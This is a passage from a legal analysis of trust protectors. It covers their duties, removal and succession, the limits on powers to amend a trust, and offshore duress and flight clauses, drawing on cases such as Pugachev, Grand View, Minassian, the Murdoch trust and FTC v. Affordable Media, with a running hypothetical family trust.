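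If Ruth's protector dismisses the investment director for refusing to propose a sale of Calder shares, the Act imposes no duties on the protector in making that decision, even though the dismissal could affect the trust more than refusing consent to a sale would. Ruth's lawyer should state in the deed that the protector holds the removal power as a fiduciary and must give the adult beneficiaries written reasons for using it. Having to give reasons would also make it harder to carry out a threat over the nephew's law firm.

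### When the settlor is the protector

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank, once one of Russia's largest private banks. After it collapsed, its liquidator claimed more than $1 billion from him. By then five New Zealand trusts held much of his property, including a London house bought for £12 million. Pugachev had funded the trusts, was one of the beneficiaries, and was the first protector of each. His adult son Victor was to succeed him as protector.

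Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* describes his powers as "unusually extensive (although not uniquely so)". He could veto payments, investments and changes to the deeds, add beneficiaries, and remove trustees "with or without cause". His office ended automatically if creditors pursued him. Mondaq's *Illusory trusts in the British Virgin Islands and section 86* explains that the veto let him stop any payment to the rest of the family, while the removal power let him replace a trustee that refused to pay him with one that would.

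In *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others*, Birss (2017) gave judgment for the bank and its liquidator in the English High Court. According to HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017), he held that protectors are not always fiduciaries. He read Pugachev's powers as personal ones that Pugachev could use selfishly, so the deeds had never taken ownership away from Pugachev. Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors [2017] EWHC 2426 (Ch)* (2017) notes that Birss had an alternative ground, that the trusts were shams. Pugachev's three young children were the only defendants who took part in the trial, and they lost.

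Mondaq's *An offshore perspective on the 'true effect' of Mr Pugachev's trusts* argues that the first ground was wrong because Pugachev had kept neither a power to cancel the trusts nor one to appoint the property to himself. If he had quarreled with his partner and demanded the house a month after creating the trust, the trustee could have refused. Replacing the trustee would not have helped him, because the new one would owe the same duties to everyone, and the other beneficiaries could ask a court to review its decisions. The vetoes also had the innocent purpose of keeping the house available for him to live in.

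This argument is persuasive about the removal power by itself, and Nims reasoned similarly about Helen Wall's. But Pugachev also had vetoes and a share in the benefits. Wall received nothing from her trusts, had no veto, and could appoint only an independent company as trustee. Pugachev could keep looking until he found a compliant trustee, and the beneficiaries with a reason to complain were his partner and small children. It is debatable whether that amounts to ownership, but he was not overseeing the trustees on behalf of his partner and children.

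A settlor who wants to be protector can reduce the risk by giving up any benefit, accepting fiduciary duties in the deed, and limiting successors to independent trustees. Ruth avoided the problem by appointing the retired lawyer.

### Removing the protector

In the 2012 Jersey case of the A and B Trusts, the protector's fault was deference to the settlors rather than self-interest. He told the court he believed his job was to make the trustees follow the settlors' wishes, though he also accepted that he had to act in the beneficiaries' best interests. Some of the beneficiaries applied to remove him. The Royal Court did so, finding that his relations with them had broken down irretrievably and that the overwhelming majority of the other adult beneficiaries wanted him to go.

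Howard Page, the commissioner who heard the case, reasoned that since a trustee need not follow a settlor's letter of wishes, a protector with limited powers like these can only try to ensure that the trustee considers it. Even the settlor could not have insisted that the trustee follow the letter, and appointing a protector did not give anyone else the right to insist on his behalf.

According to Ogier, an offshore law firm, a court can remove a protector because the office is fiduciary, and its main guide is the welfare of the beneficiaries. Hostility justifies removal only if keeping the protector in office would harm the running of the trust, but no misconduct is required. The test comes from *Letterstedt v Broers*, an 1884 Privy Council decision about trustees. Mondaq's *Clarity on the scope of a trust protector's responsibilities* adds that courts do not use the power lightly. A court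 would need some other basis for removing a protector who is not a fiduciary, which is one more reason for a deed to make the protector a fiduciary.

Courts are right to be cautious about removing protectors, because a protector who does her job well will annoy people. In a dispute Mills & Reeve describe, a trust had two classes of protector who had to agree unanimously. The Class A protectors had been chosen for their financial expertise. Their opponents accused them of having the trustee hire investment firms in which they had an interest, and then protecting those firms. In what appears to be the same case, Mondaq reports that a beneficiary asked them to step down in favor of someone she and the trustee would select. They refused, saying they did not have to "simply do what they are told".

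Their reply would have been a good one from a protector with no conflict of interest, because neither a trustee nor a single beneficiary should choose the trustee's overseer. But their alleged financial interest made it impossible for outsiders to tell whether they were acting on principle or protecting themselves. The court would have had an easier case if the deed had barred protectors from doing any business with the trust.

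The X Trusts clauses that Briggs and Richards summarize let a protector resign but mention no power for anyone to dismiss one, so a beneficiary would probably have to go to court. Ruth's deed could provide a cheaper way to remove a protector, but each candidate for the power has drawbacks. The trust company and the directors would be able to dismiss the person who oversees them. The adult beneficiaries have the best reason to care, but if they could dismiss the protector at will, they could press her to approve payments that use up the younger grandchildren's money. A fixed term of, say, six years avoids most of these problems. The protector's term ends without anyone having to prove fault, and an outsider, such as the head of the state bar association, decides whether to reappoint her.

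### Filling a vacancy

Protectors die, resign and lose capacity, and many trusts last longer than any individual. In the X Trusts each protector can appoint a successor, and if none does, the trustees can. The trustees need no consent while the office is empty, so they have a reason to delay appointing a protector, and when they do appoint one, they choose their own overseer.

The deed in *Rawcliffe* had the opposite problem, because the trust could not function without a protector. The Calder trust could take a middle course by naming two successors in advance and requiring the trust company to ask a court for an appointment if both decline within 60 days. Routine business would continue in the meantime, but sales of Calder shares would wait.

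If the deed is silent, the Uniform Act fills some of the gap. Morley and Sitkoff found that no earlier statute dealt comprehensively with matters such as a director's acceptance of office, pay and replacement. The Act applies the rules for trustees to these matters. Ruth's protector is a trust director because she holds a consent power, so a court could remove her as it could a trustee. Under the Uniform Trust Code's order for filling a trustee vacancy, the choice would go first to anyone the deed names, then to the main beneficiaries if they all agree, and then to the court.

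### What a professional protector adds

A company can serve as protector for generations, which solves much of the succession problem. It also has procedures, staff to read accounts and, usually, insurance. In *Piedmont*, the corporate fiduciary became protector after the family's father, a principal beneficiary of both trusts, resigned. He might have found it hard to question the trustees' plan without favoring one of his children.

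The main drawback of appointing a professional as protector is the loss of knowledge of the family, which was the reason for having a protector. Professionals also want protection from lawsuits. In the X Trusts litigation, the trial judge observed that they usually refuse to make substantive decisions without an indemnity, which most of those deeds did not give them. A settlor who grants a broad indemnity pays for a professional's skill but gives up much of the right to complain if it is missing. She should limit the indemnity to mistakes made honestly and with care.

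Professional protectors may also depend on trust companies for referrals, so a settlor should ask how many of a firm's appointments came through the trustee it would oversee.

A professional protector's fee varies with the powers and the size of the trust. An assumed fee of $25,000 a year would take 0.05 percent of the Calder trust's value annually and total $1 million over 40 years, before any growth on that money. Preventing one sale of the $17 million block at a 10 percent discount would save $1.7 million, more than the total fees. For a trust worth $2 million, the same fee would take 1.25 percent a year, which could exceed the trustee's own charge. A small trust would usually do better with an unpaid friend who can replace the trustee, has a named successor, and receives the accounts every year.

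## Powers to amend the trust and their limits

Replacing a trustee does not help when the problem is the trust's terms. Large family trusts are often irrevocable, partly to limit estate tax. Such a trust can normally be changed only if the beneficiaries agree or a court orders it (Fortune, 2024). In the Calder trust, the youngest beneficiary is three and others may not be born yet, so the beneficiaries cannot all agree, and going to court takes time and money. Settlors often avoid needing either by writing a power to amend into the deed.

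### Why settlors allow changes, and how far

Florida lets trusts created since July 2022 last for up to 1,000 years. *Trust protectors under current Florida law*, written when the limit was 360 years, cites uncertain tax law and changes in the beneficiaries' lives as reasons to let a protector adapt the terms over such a long period. A drafter can plan for some changes. Zaven Minassian, a Florida man, signed terms in 2008 that would create two trusts at his death if the federal estate tax was in force, and one if it was not. The tax had lapsed when he died in 2010, so only one trust was created. But a drafter cannot write an alternative for every law that might pass over several centuries.

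Drafting errors are the other common reason. Minassian's trust handled the estate tax well but did not make clear whether his children's shares belonged to the same trust as his wife's or to a new one. The family was still in court over the consequences in 2018.

The narrowest amendment powers cover only administration, such as fees, accounts and the form of notices. Ruth's protector has a power of this kind. Minassian's terms went further, letting a protector correct ambiguities and drafting errors. The broadest powers let their holder change who benefits. The Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) concerned a Bermuda deed that let the trustee amend every provision except the one making the trust irrevocable. A separate clause let the trustee add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary.

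A broad power to amend a trust can be used to respond to more unforeseen events, but it leaves the beneficiaries less certain of receiving anything. How much less certain depends on the limits set by the trust deed and the general law.

### The words of the clause

Minassian's wife, Paula, became sole trustee when he died. She could pay herself income and capital for her health, education and maintenance, and his two children would share whatever remained at her death. The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian* (2014) describes how the children sued her for mismanaging the trust and demanded accounts. Paula replied that they had no right to sue because they were not beneficiaries of her trust, which would end when she died, and their shares would then go into new trusts. The trial judge found the trust's wording unclear and let the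 case continue.

Paula then used a clause that let her appoint a protector, and chose the lawyer who had drafted the trust. He amended the terms to state that anything left at her death would pass to a new trust for the children, which was the reading she had just failed to persuade the judge to adopt.

The clause required the protector to determine Zaven's intent and to consider the interests of current and future beneficiaries. He could then amend the trust only if the change would benefit the beneficiaries as a group or further Zaven's "probable wishes in an appropriate way". The trial judge held that the amendment did neither, because it would stop the children from challenging Paula and because Zaven had plainly meant them to share in the same trust.

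The appeal court reversed. It pointed out that one article ended the wife's trust at her death, another disclaimed any wish for a common trust, and a third divided the property into "shares". The terms were therefore ambiguous, so the protector could correct them. He could disadvantage the children as long as he furthered Zaven's wishes. To determine those wishes, the court relied on the protector's own uncontradicted testimony that the couple's lives had revolved around horse racing and legal gambling, that Zaven wanted Paula to go on living that way, and that Zaven had expected his children to sue.

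The court's reading of the clause is sound, but its evidence was thin. The main witness to Zaven's wishes was a lawyer explaining his own drafting, whom the defendant had appointed during the lawsuit. His account may well have been true, but a settlor who wants more assurance than that could bar amendments that affect a pending lawsuit.

The amendment did not end the children's case. Nakamura's *Rachins v. Minassian* summarizes a 2018 appeal in which the protector's changes stood. According to the legal research site Midpage, the court still held that the children could challenge an improper, arbitrary or capricious use of Paula's discretion. Paula therefore remained accountable for how she handled the property during her life, even though the protector had settled what would happen to it at her death.

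### The purpose of the power

An amendment can fit the words of the clause and still fail, because the holder must use the power for a purpose for which the settlor gave it. *Grand View* is the leading modern example, though the trustee made the decision in that case, not a protector.

On May 10, 2001, the brothers YC Wang and YT Wang, who had built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest businesses, had two Bermuda trusts set up. One was for their children and later descendants, and held a company whose Formosa shares were worth about $90 million. The other held about $567 million of shares for charitable and business purposes and could not benefit the family.

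By 2005 the brothers had decided to keep their personal shareholdings, which their children would inherit, and concluded that the children no longer needed a private trust. The directors of the family trust's trustee agreed. In September 2005 the directors used the power to add and exclude beneficiaries to bring in the purpose trust, remove every member of the family, and transfer all the property. They did not ask a court to approve the decision first. One of YC Wang's sons sued in 2018. The shares had risen greatly in value by then, and were worth about $560 million when the case reached Bermuda's Court of Appeal.

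The trial judge, Kawaley, ruled for the family, and the Court of Appeal reversed him. In December 2022 the Privy Council restored Kawaley's result. It accepted that the clause was wide enough to cover what the trustee had done. A trustee counted as a "person", and the clause placed no limit on whom the trustee could add or exclude. But the scope of a power and its purpose are separate questions. The judges determined the purpose objectively, as it stood when the deed was made, from three main facts:

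- The descendants were the only people named as possible recipients, and the deed also gave them whatever remained after 100 years.
- The brothers had created a separate trust for public purposes on the same day, with no link between the two.
- The wide wording had an ordinary explanation, because the trustee might need to add a spouse, a stepchild, or a charity that a family member felt bound to support.

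The purpose of the clause was therefore to further the interests of one or more of the beneficiaries, and removing all of them could not do that. The parties agreed that the decision was void.

The trustee's best argument was that it had done what the brothers wanted, with their own money. The judges accepted that a trustee may consider a settlor's later wishes when using its powers. But those wishes cannot change the power's purpose, because the deed gave the beneficiaries rights on the day it took effect. If later wishes could change the purpose, an irrevocable trust would give the beneficiaries very little.

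The clause in *Grand View* was not strictly a power of amendment, because the deed itself allowed beneficiaries to be added and removed. The judges discussed amendment because the family's lawyers argued that no power may ever be used to destroy the basic character, or "substratum", of a trust. They rejected this as an absolute rule. Some modern trusts deliberately allow fundamental changes, as a New South Wales court recognized in 1990. But the judges accepted "a strong presumption" against using an amendment power to alter the trust's purpose. An English judge had applied the same idea to company pension schemes in 1987, holding that the power to change the rules existed to promote the schemes' purposes.

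*Grand View* will be harder to apply to offshore trusts whose deeds name almost nobody and whose beneficiaries are really chosen later, through private letters. The judges distinguished such trusts but did not decide the limits of a trustee's powers in them.

### Good faith and loyalty

The proper-purpose rule applies even when people act honestly. In *Grand View*, the trustee's decision was void although the court assumed that the trustee had given its true reasons. Fiduciaries must also act loyally and in good faith, and the outcome of the Murdoch family's dispute in Nevada depended on those duties.

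According to WGLT (2024), Rupert Murdoch had promised his four eldest children equal control of his media companies as a concession in his second divorce. He later tried to change the irrevocable family trust so that his son Lachlan alone would control the votes after his death. Murdoch, as settlor, rather than a protector, made the attempt, and the trustee, a Reno company called Cruden Financial Services, approved it.

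The power to amend was narrow. Fortune reports that in the summer of 2024 the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, ruled that Murdoch could change the trust if he showed that he was acting in good faith and for the sole benefit of his heirs. This is stricter than the purpose in *Grand View*, where benefiting one family member could have been enough. According to Fortune (2024), Murdoch argued that Lachlan's control was in the financial interests of all the children. That is possible, since disagreement among four controlling owners can damage a company, but his correspondence suggested another aim. NV's *Проблемний син і боротьба за спадок* reports that he said it would be a catastrophe if the companies fell into the wrong hands and thought their editorial position important for democracy.

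In December 2024 Gorman found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in "bad faith", as PBS's *Probate commissioner rejects Rupert Murdoch's attempt to change family trust* (2024) reported from a sealed copy. The court later released the 96-page document, and Realtid's *Hemliga handlingarna avslöjar spelet bakom Murdochs tronskifte* describes the findings. Murdoch had relied on a memo by his daughter Elisabeth's representative as evidence that his son James was a source of trouble, but Gorman read it as a proposal to appoint a mediator. Lachlan had also told his father, without evidence, that James was the source for a critical book. Lachlan's own adviser had, with Lachlan's approval, given the writer more than 14 hours of interviews.

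Gorman also found that the trustee and the three managing directors who approved the change had abused their discretion and breached their duty of loyalty. A trustee whose approval is needed for an amendment therefore has to judge for itself whether the change serves the beneficiaries, even if the settlor is powerful and still alive.

The ruling has limited force as precedent because it was a recommendation, subject to review by a judge, and the family settled before a final judgment. In *The New York Times Company v. The Second Judicial District Court* (FindLaw), the Nevada Supreme Court notes that the trial court apparently dismissed the case on September 19, 2025. The Supreme Court held that the trial court was wrong to seal nearly the whole file, a step that at first concealed even the existence of the case.

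Under the settlement, James, Elisabeth and their half-sister Prudence left the trust for about $1.1 billion each. A new trust running until 2050 benefits Lachlan and his two youngest sisters. Murdoch secured control for Lachlan, but he had to bargain for it. The $3.3 billion total also bought out the three siblings' financial interests, so it doesn't measure the value of their votes alone.

#### Judging a director who can modify a trust

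The Uniform Act compares a trust director to a trustee in a like position, and this comparison also applies to amendments. Morley and Sitkoff consider it specific but flexible enough for the immense variety of powers that directors hold. A director who can modify a trust is most naturally compared to a trustee with the same power.

A beneficiary cannot defeat an amendment merely by showing that it made her worse off, because some settlors grant the power so that the holder can move benefits from one person to another. The court should ask whether a loyal, careful trustee could have made the same change for the purpose the settlor had in mind. *Grand View* does not bind American courts, but it is a useful comparison because a trustee held the power in that case.

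The Act may not cover every power to amend. A protector who can add beneficiaries might argue that she holds a nonfiduciary power of appointment, which the Act excludes. Ruth's lawyer should state in the trust that the protector holds every amendment power as a fiduciary.

### Tax consequences

Saving tax can be a good reason to amend. The Privy Council gave the example of excluding a beneficiary whose membership of the class would expose the others to tax. But an amendment power can create a tax bill even if nobody uses it.

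US estate tax treats a person as owning property that she could have given to herself, her estate, her creditors or her estate's creditors. If Ruth's protector could name herself a beneficiary and pay herself the capital, the $50 million might count as the protector's when she died. At the top federal rate of 40 percent, the tax could reach $20 million. The Wang family's deed, which the brothers had planned with lawyers in New York and Bermuda, let the trustee delegate the power to add beneficiaries but barred the delegate from using it in favor of the same four recipients.

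The settlor faces the same danger if she keeps the power herself, which is a strong reason to give it to an independent protector.

### Law that the deed cannot override

The Minassian children argued that Florida law did not allow a protector to amend a trust. They first relied on the old rule that a trustee may not delegate discretionary decisions. The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal answered that the settlor, not the trustee, had delegated the power. The children then argued that the sections of Florida's trust code on modifying trusts set out the only permitted methods. The court rejected this too, because another section expressly lets a trust's terms give "a trustee or other person" a power to direct modification, and that section would otherwise have no effect.

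Courts are less willing to accept clauses that stop them from reviewing a protector's decisions. The Business Times' *High Court rules against Julius Baer's Singapore trust arm* describes a 2026 dispute over the Moss Trust, which holds more than $50 million. The latest deed gave the protector "absolute authorisation" to resolve conflicts and ambiguities in the trust and its amendments. The trustee argued that this clause improperly excluded the court, and the judge agreed, although the trustee lost overall. Drew & Napier, the law firm that had defended the clause, warned that the ruling could affect many offshore trusts with similar wording.

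The Minassian terms also made the protector's decisions "binding and conclusive on all persons", and the Florida court upheld them. But the court checked whether the terms were ambiguous and whether the protector had furthered Zaven's wishes, so it did not treat the protector's decision as final in every respect. The two cases may therefore differ less than their results suggest. A safe clause lets the protector resolve an ambiguity but leaves a court free to decide whether one exists.

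The Moss dispute also shows how doubtful amendments can delay a family's inheritance. The settlor's wife was the main beneficiary, and the trustee was supposed to distribute everything to the children when she died in late 2024. According to Drew & Napier, the trustee had not questioned the latest deed before her death. It then claimed that every amendment after 2019 was probably invalid and that the 2017 terms applied. It made no distribution, and the family had to sue.

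### Two amendments to the Calder trust

Ruth's deed lets the protector amend only "the administrative terms". Suppose Congress lets a trust deduct the cost of preparing its tax returns only if the trust's terms set that cost separately. The deed gives the trust company a single fee of $200,000 a year. The protector amends the deed to divide the fee into $60,000 for tax returns and $140,000 for everything else. At an income tax rate of 37 percent, the deduction saves $22,200 a year.

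Suppose the trust sells the $17 million block of Calder shares. The deed's accounting clause, one of its administrative terms, treats sale proceeds as capital. Ruth's daughter tells the protector that she and her brother need money now, and the protector amends the clause to count proceeds from Calder shares as income. Ignoring tax on the sale, Ruth's two children would each receive $8.5 million, and the six grandchildren would each eventually lose about $2.8 million.

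| Limit | Dividing the fee | Treating sale proceeds as income |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the clause | Fees are administrative | Arguable, because the accounting clause is an administrative term |
| Proper purpose | Helps the trust run at a lower cost | Moves property from one generation to another |
| Good faith and loyalty | No beneficiary loses and the protector gains nothing | Favors the children who asked for the change |
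| Tax | Saves $22,200 a year | Puts $17 million into the children's own taxable estates, at a possible cost of $6.8 million |
| Mandatory law | No conflict | The deed cannot excuse the protector if she acted in bad faith |

The fee amendment should stand. The accounting amendment should fail, mainly because it goes beyond the purpose of the protector's power. Ruth gave her that power to keep the trust running smoothly, and a change that gives the children a third of the trust's value is administrative only in form. The protector also has a trustee's duty of impartiality when she amends the terms, and she ignored the grandchildren's interests.

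The trust company has good reason to doubt that the protector had the power to make this amendment, so it should ask a court before distributing the $17 million under the new clause. A mistake would be expensive to correct, since the children might spend the money before a grandchild was old enough to sue.

A narrow power also blocks some changes that most families would welcome. Suppose Ruth's son marries a woman with a baby and raises the boy as his own without adopting him. Under the wide clause in *Grand View*, a trustee could probably have added him. Ruth's protector cannot, because adding a beneficiary is not an administrative matter. The family would have to go to court. Ruth could have allowed for this by letting the protector add a stepchild whom one of her children had raised for at least five years. A power to add "any person" would be much riskier.

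Whatever the scope of the power, the deed should require the protector to give 60 days' written notice of any amendment, with reasons, to the adult beneficiaries and to someone appointed to speak for the minors. They could then object while the property was still in the trust. The challenge in *Grand View* began more than 12 years after the trustee had voted to empty the family's trust.

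## Duress and flight clauses in offshore trusts

In most of the disputes so far, a court with power over the trustee could make the final decision. A settlor who fears creditors can try to avoid this by putting her own money into an asset protection trust, usually remaining a beneficiary, and choosing a trustee in a country whose courts do not enforce foreign judgments. An American judge who rules for her creditors cannot make that trustee pay, but he can order the settlor to get the money back. Lawyers write duress and flight clauses to prevent such an order from recovering the money.

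### How the clauses work

Suppose a settlor in Nevada loses a lawsuit, and the judge orders her to have her foreign trustee return the money to the United States. She writes to the trustee as ordered, but a duress clause requires the trustee to ignore her letter because she wrote it under compulsion. Some deeds also remove her from any office she holds in the trust as soon as the court makes its order, so she has no powers left for the judge to order her to use.

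A flight clause lets the trustee or protector move the trust to another country when a threat appears. A trustee there takes over the property, and a creditor who has already hired lawyers in the first country has to start again. In one case described in Alper Law's *Offshore Trust Case Law*, Robert Brennan put $5 million of municipal securities into a Gibraltar trust in 1994, during his civil trial against the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The trustee later moved the trust to Mauritius and then to Nevis. When the official collecting Brennan's assets for his creditors sued in Nevis, the court dismissed the claim because it had no basis in Nevis law. The creditors eventually recovered some of the money through a settlement.

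A single clause can serve as both a duress clause and a flight clause. The trust deed in the leading American case defined an "event of duress" to include any order by any court in the world that, in the protector's opinion, would restrict the trustee's control of the property. Under the deed, a trustee living where such an event happened was automatically removed. Title passed to the remaining trustee elsewhere, and the trust's place of administration moved with it.

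### The Andersons and their trustee

That deed belonged to Denyse and Michael Anderson of San Diego, who created their trust in the Cook Islands, a small South Pacific country, in July 1995. They were its beneficiaries and protectors, and were co-trustees with AsiaCiti, a local trust company. About two years later, their telemarketing firm began selling investors a share in the sales of products such as talking pet tags, promising a return of 50 percent within 90 days. The scheme paid earlier investors with later investors' money. According to the federal appeals court's decision in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (9th Cir. 1999), the firm may have raised at least $13 million and kept about $6.3 million in commissions.

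The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the Andersons in April 1998. The trial judge ordered them to bring home their foreign assets, which the FTC put at almost $1.3 million. On May 12 they faxed AsiaCiti to ask for the money. AsiaCiti answered that the judge's order was an event of duress, removed them as co-trustees and refused to pay. The Andersons told the judge that they could do no more.

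The FTC then pointed out that they were also the protectors, and they immediately tried to resign. On June 17 the judge jailed them for civil contempt, which lets a court fine or confine someone until they obey an order. They spent about six months in custody.

The appeal court upheld the finding of contempt because the Andersons, as protectors, controlled the duress clause. Whether an event of duress had occurred depended on their opinion, and their written certificate was conclusive. In the court's view, they could have certified that no event of duress had occurred, and AsiaCiti would then have had no ground to refuse. They had also drawn more than $1 million from the trust earlier to pay their taxes. The court took their attempt to resign as a sign that they knew they were in control, though people facing jail might try to resign whether or not they believed that.

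The ruling depended on the kind of power the protectors held. The judges thought a court could compel a protector to use an affirmative power, such as appointing a new trustee, but perhaps could not compel one who had only vetoes. A court cannot use a veto to bring money home, because a veto cannot start a payment.

### The same trust in its home court

In December 1998 the Andersons tried to do what the American judge wanted. The FTC had become the sole shareholder of a new Cook Islands company, and the couple signed deeds appointing this company as trustee in place of AsiaCiti and as protector in place of themselves. The judge ordered their release on the day they signed the last deed. AsiaCiti rejected the deeds and asked its own court for directions.

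In August 1999, two months after the American appeal, the High Court of the Cook Islands (1999) held that the new appointments were invalid. Under the trust deed, nobody could use a protector's power for the benefit of an "Excluded Person", a term that covered every court outside the Cook Islands and every creditor or claimant of the settlors. The new appointments would have helped the FTC and the American court. The High Court did not find that the Andersons had signed under duress, because they had sworn that they acted freely and their imprisonment was lawful where it happened.

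This ruling casts doubt on the appeal court's main reason. A certificate from the Andersons that no duress had occurred would also have benefited the FTC, so a Cook Islands judge would probably have held it invalid too. The appeal court may have overestimated what the couple could do by then. Its decision is still defensible, because the Andersons had to prove that they could not comply, and they never tested this by sending the certificate.

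### The test for impossibility

The US Supreme Court accepted in *Rylander* (1983) that a court has no reason to pursue civil contempt against someone who cannot obey. The purpose is to make him comply, and confinement cannot produce an act that is beyond his power. The defense works in steps:

1. The other side shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant violated a specific order.
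2. The defendant must then show "categorically and in detail" why he could not comply.
3. He must also have made all reasonable efforts in good faith, so a letter that he knows the trustee will ignore is not enough.
4. The trial judge decides whether to believe him, and an appeal court will overturn that finding only for clear error.

The Ninth Circuit set an especially high burden in cases about asset protection trusts. It quoted a 1997 law journal article noting that a settlor could order the trustee to return the money "knowing full well that the trustee will not comply". That gives judges good reason to doubt any settlor who produces a letter with such an order.

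Courts disagree about whether debtors who cannot comply with a court order can use that as a defense if they caused the inability themselves. The Andersons argued that the defense applies whatever the cause. The appeal court doubted this but did not decide the question, and another federal appeal court decided it three years later.

### Stephan Lawrence's imprisonment

In January 1991 Stephan Lawrence, an options trader in Florida, put about $7 million into a trust in Jersey. Two months later he lost a $20.4 million arbitration. According to an earlier opinion in the case, on Casemine, the trust had meanwhile come under the law of Mauritius. A duress clause was added in 1993. In 1995 an amendment excluded Lawrence from ever benefiting, so on paper he had no interest left when he filed for bankruptcy in 1997.

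In *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit rejected Lawrence's claim that he could not obey a bankruptcy court's order to hand over his offshore trust's assets. He had kept the power to appoint new trustees, who could reverse his exclusion as a beneficiary and pay him everything. Lawrence had named the bankruptcy official as trustee at the last minute and heard nothing back. The court did not consider this a good-faith effort because he must have known that the existing trustees would ignore it. It also held that the trust's duress clause was void against his creditors under Florida law.

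The court added that even if Lawrence had been unable to comply, this would not have excused him, because he had created the impossibility himself. The argument for this rule is that anyone could otherwise gain immunity from court orders by signing the right deed in advance. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the purpose of civil contempt, which is to compel compliance. Confining a debtor who cannot comply achieves nothing, even if he is to blame. The court did not have to resolve this conflict, because it had already found that Lawrence could comply.

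Lawrence went to prison in September 2000 under a fine of $10,000 a day, or about $21.9 million over six years, more than the award he was avoiding. The appeal court told the bankruptcy judge to reconsider his confinement at reasonable intervals. A judge who becomes convinced that a debtor will never give in has to release him, even if he could pay, because the confinement has become a punishment. After more than six years, federal judge Alan Gold reached that conclusion. According to Wealth Management's *The United States Of Asset Protection*, he found that Lawrence had come to value his money more than his liberty. The bankruptcy case closed in 2016 without recovering the trust assets.

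A debtor jailed for contempt is eventually released if he holds out long enough, but nobody can tell him in advance how long that will be. The longest such confinement in the United States lasted more than 14 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Briefing* (2009). H. Beatty Chadwick was held for failing to produce $2.5 million in a divorce that involved no trust.

### Debtors who avoided jail

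Arline Grant had more formal control than the Andersons did. Her husband Raymond had set up trusts in Bermuda and Jersey in 1983 and 1984, and the deeds let her replace the trustees in her "sole and unreviewable discretion". In 2003 the US government won a tax judgment of $36 million. A court then ordered her to appoint an American trustee or bring the money back.

*Score One for the Foreign Trust* (Rothschild, 2008) reports that she asked both trustees for the money and they refused. Their lawyers had told them that handing it over would breach their duty to the other beneficiaries, the Grants' children, and that her use of the removal power would be invalid. In May 2008 the court declined to hold her in contempt because she had made a real effort and failed. The trusts were also much older than the tax judgment. The trustees' ordinary duty to the children was enough to keep the money offshore.

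The court later learned that the trustees had paid $506,630 into her children's accounts, and in 2013 it held her in contempt after all. It withdrew the order that December at the request of both sides. The government recovered only what the trustees had paid out.

Joseph Rensin owed the FTC $13.4 million, and his trust had moved from the Cook Islands to Belize. In 2019 a Florida bankruptcy court held that creditors were entitled to the trust's assets under Florida law, but it refused to order him to hand them over because he had no legal ability to control the trust's administration. A Belize court had already told the trustee not to obey turnover orders from any other court.

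Few recent rulings bear directly on these clauses. The list of 46 decisions on Alper Law's page, current to September 2026, includes no court opinion later than 2019. Courts do still order people to bring money back from abroad, as in one Michigan case that involved no trust. *Order Adjudging Defendant in Contempt of Court*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, concerns James Kelly, who owed $929,904.94 in penalties over foreign bank accounts. In October 2023 the court ordered him to bring back enough money to pay, and it later imposed a daily fine and issued a warrant for his arrest.

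Offshore courts also use contempt to enforce their own orders. Comsure's *Jersey and The Royal Rift* describes a dispute over a $200 million family trust in which Jersey's Royal Court fined one of the parties, Princess Camilla, for contempt. The family settled the main case in 2024, but in October 2025 the court refused to discharge the contempt fully, holding that she could not "simply walk away".

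### The planners' defense

Lawyers who set up these trusts argue that some legal claims are unjust. An American jury may award far more than the harm done, and a defendant who wins usually has to pay his own lawyers. They say a surgeon who moves her savings abroad years before any patient complains has cheated nobody and is doing much the same as a business owner who forms a limited company.

Supporters of these clauses also argue that they give the debtor leverage in settlement. Suppose a creditor with a $4 million judgment thinks that suing abroad would cost $400,000 and have a 25 percent chance of recovering the full amount. Pursuing the trust is worth $600,000 to him on average, so he should accept an offer of $700,000. Blake Harris Law, which sells Cook Islands trusts, tells clients that most creditors eventually negotiate and that contempt has never brought the assets back in any reported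 case.

That last claim is wrong. Alper Law sells the same kind of trust, and its own page includes several cases in which creditors were paid:

| Debtor | Time in custody | What the creditors obtained |
|---|---|---|
| The Andersons | About six months | $1.2 million from the trustee, against a judgment of $26.6 million |
| Jamie Goldstein | Under two weeks | $586,739, deposited with the court |
| Andris Pukke | About five weeks | All three of his trusts; the receiver reported recoveries of $48.0 million |
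| Stephan Lawrence | More than six years | Nothing from the trust |
| Jamie Solow | Four months | Nothing from the trusts; his wife agreed to pay $1 million |

Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* reports that the judgment against the Andersons went unpaid. While in custody, Goldstein asked his Cook Islands trustee to end the trust, and the trustee and the protector agreed. Apparently, a trustee can release the money if it wants to.

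These results do not show how often the clauses succeed, because creditors who give up or settle early leave no court opinion. The missing cases would favor the planners. But the reported creditors include defrauded investors, tax authorities and divorcing spouses, and few of them resemble the surgeon's greedy patient. A creditor also weighs the same costs and chances of recovery whether his claim is exaggerated or he lost his savings to a fraud. The courts' main objection is that the settlor decides for herself which claims are unjust, and the clause then works against all claims, including those a court has upheld.

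### Whose orders the clause keeps out

Grammatikova and Konstantinidou (2026), in *A Four‑Lock Fortress*, argue that dividing power among several people is the settlor's strongest protection, because no single person can seize control. They concede that the arrangement can also frustrate regulators and investigators. Their claim that the Cook Islands court upheld duress clauses without hesitation overstates the 1999 judgment, because both sides agreed that an event of duress had occurred and the court decided the dispute on the Excluded Person clause.

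Dividing power between trustees and protectors can serve different purposes. The protectors of the X Trusts in Bermuda could stop a proposal they thought unwise, and a court could review both them and the trustees. In the Andersons' deed, the protector's opinion about duress helped decide whether a foreign court's order would have any effect. It did nothing to restrain the trustee, and using it removed a check without replacing it.

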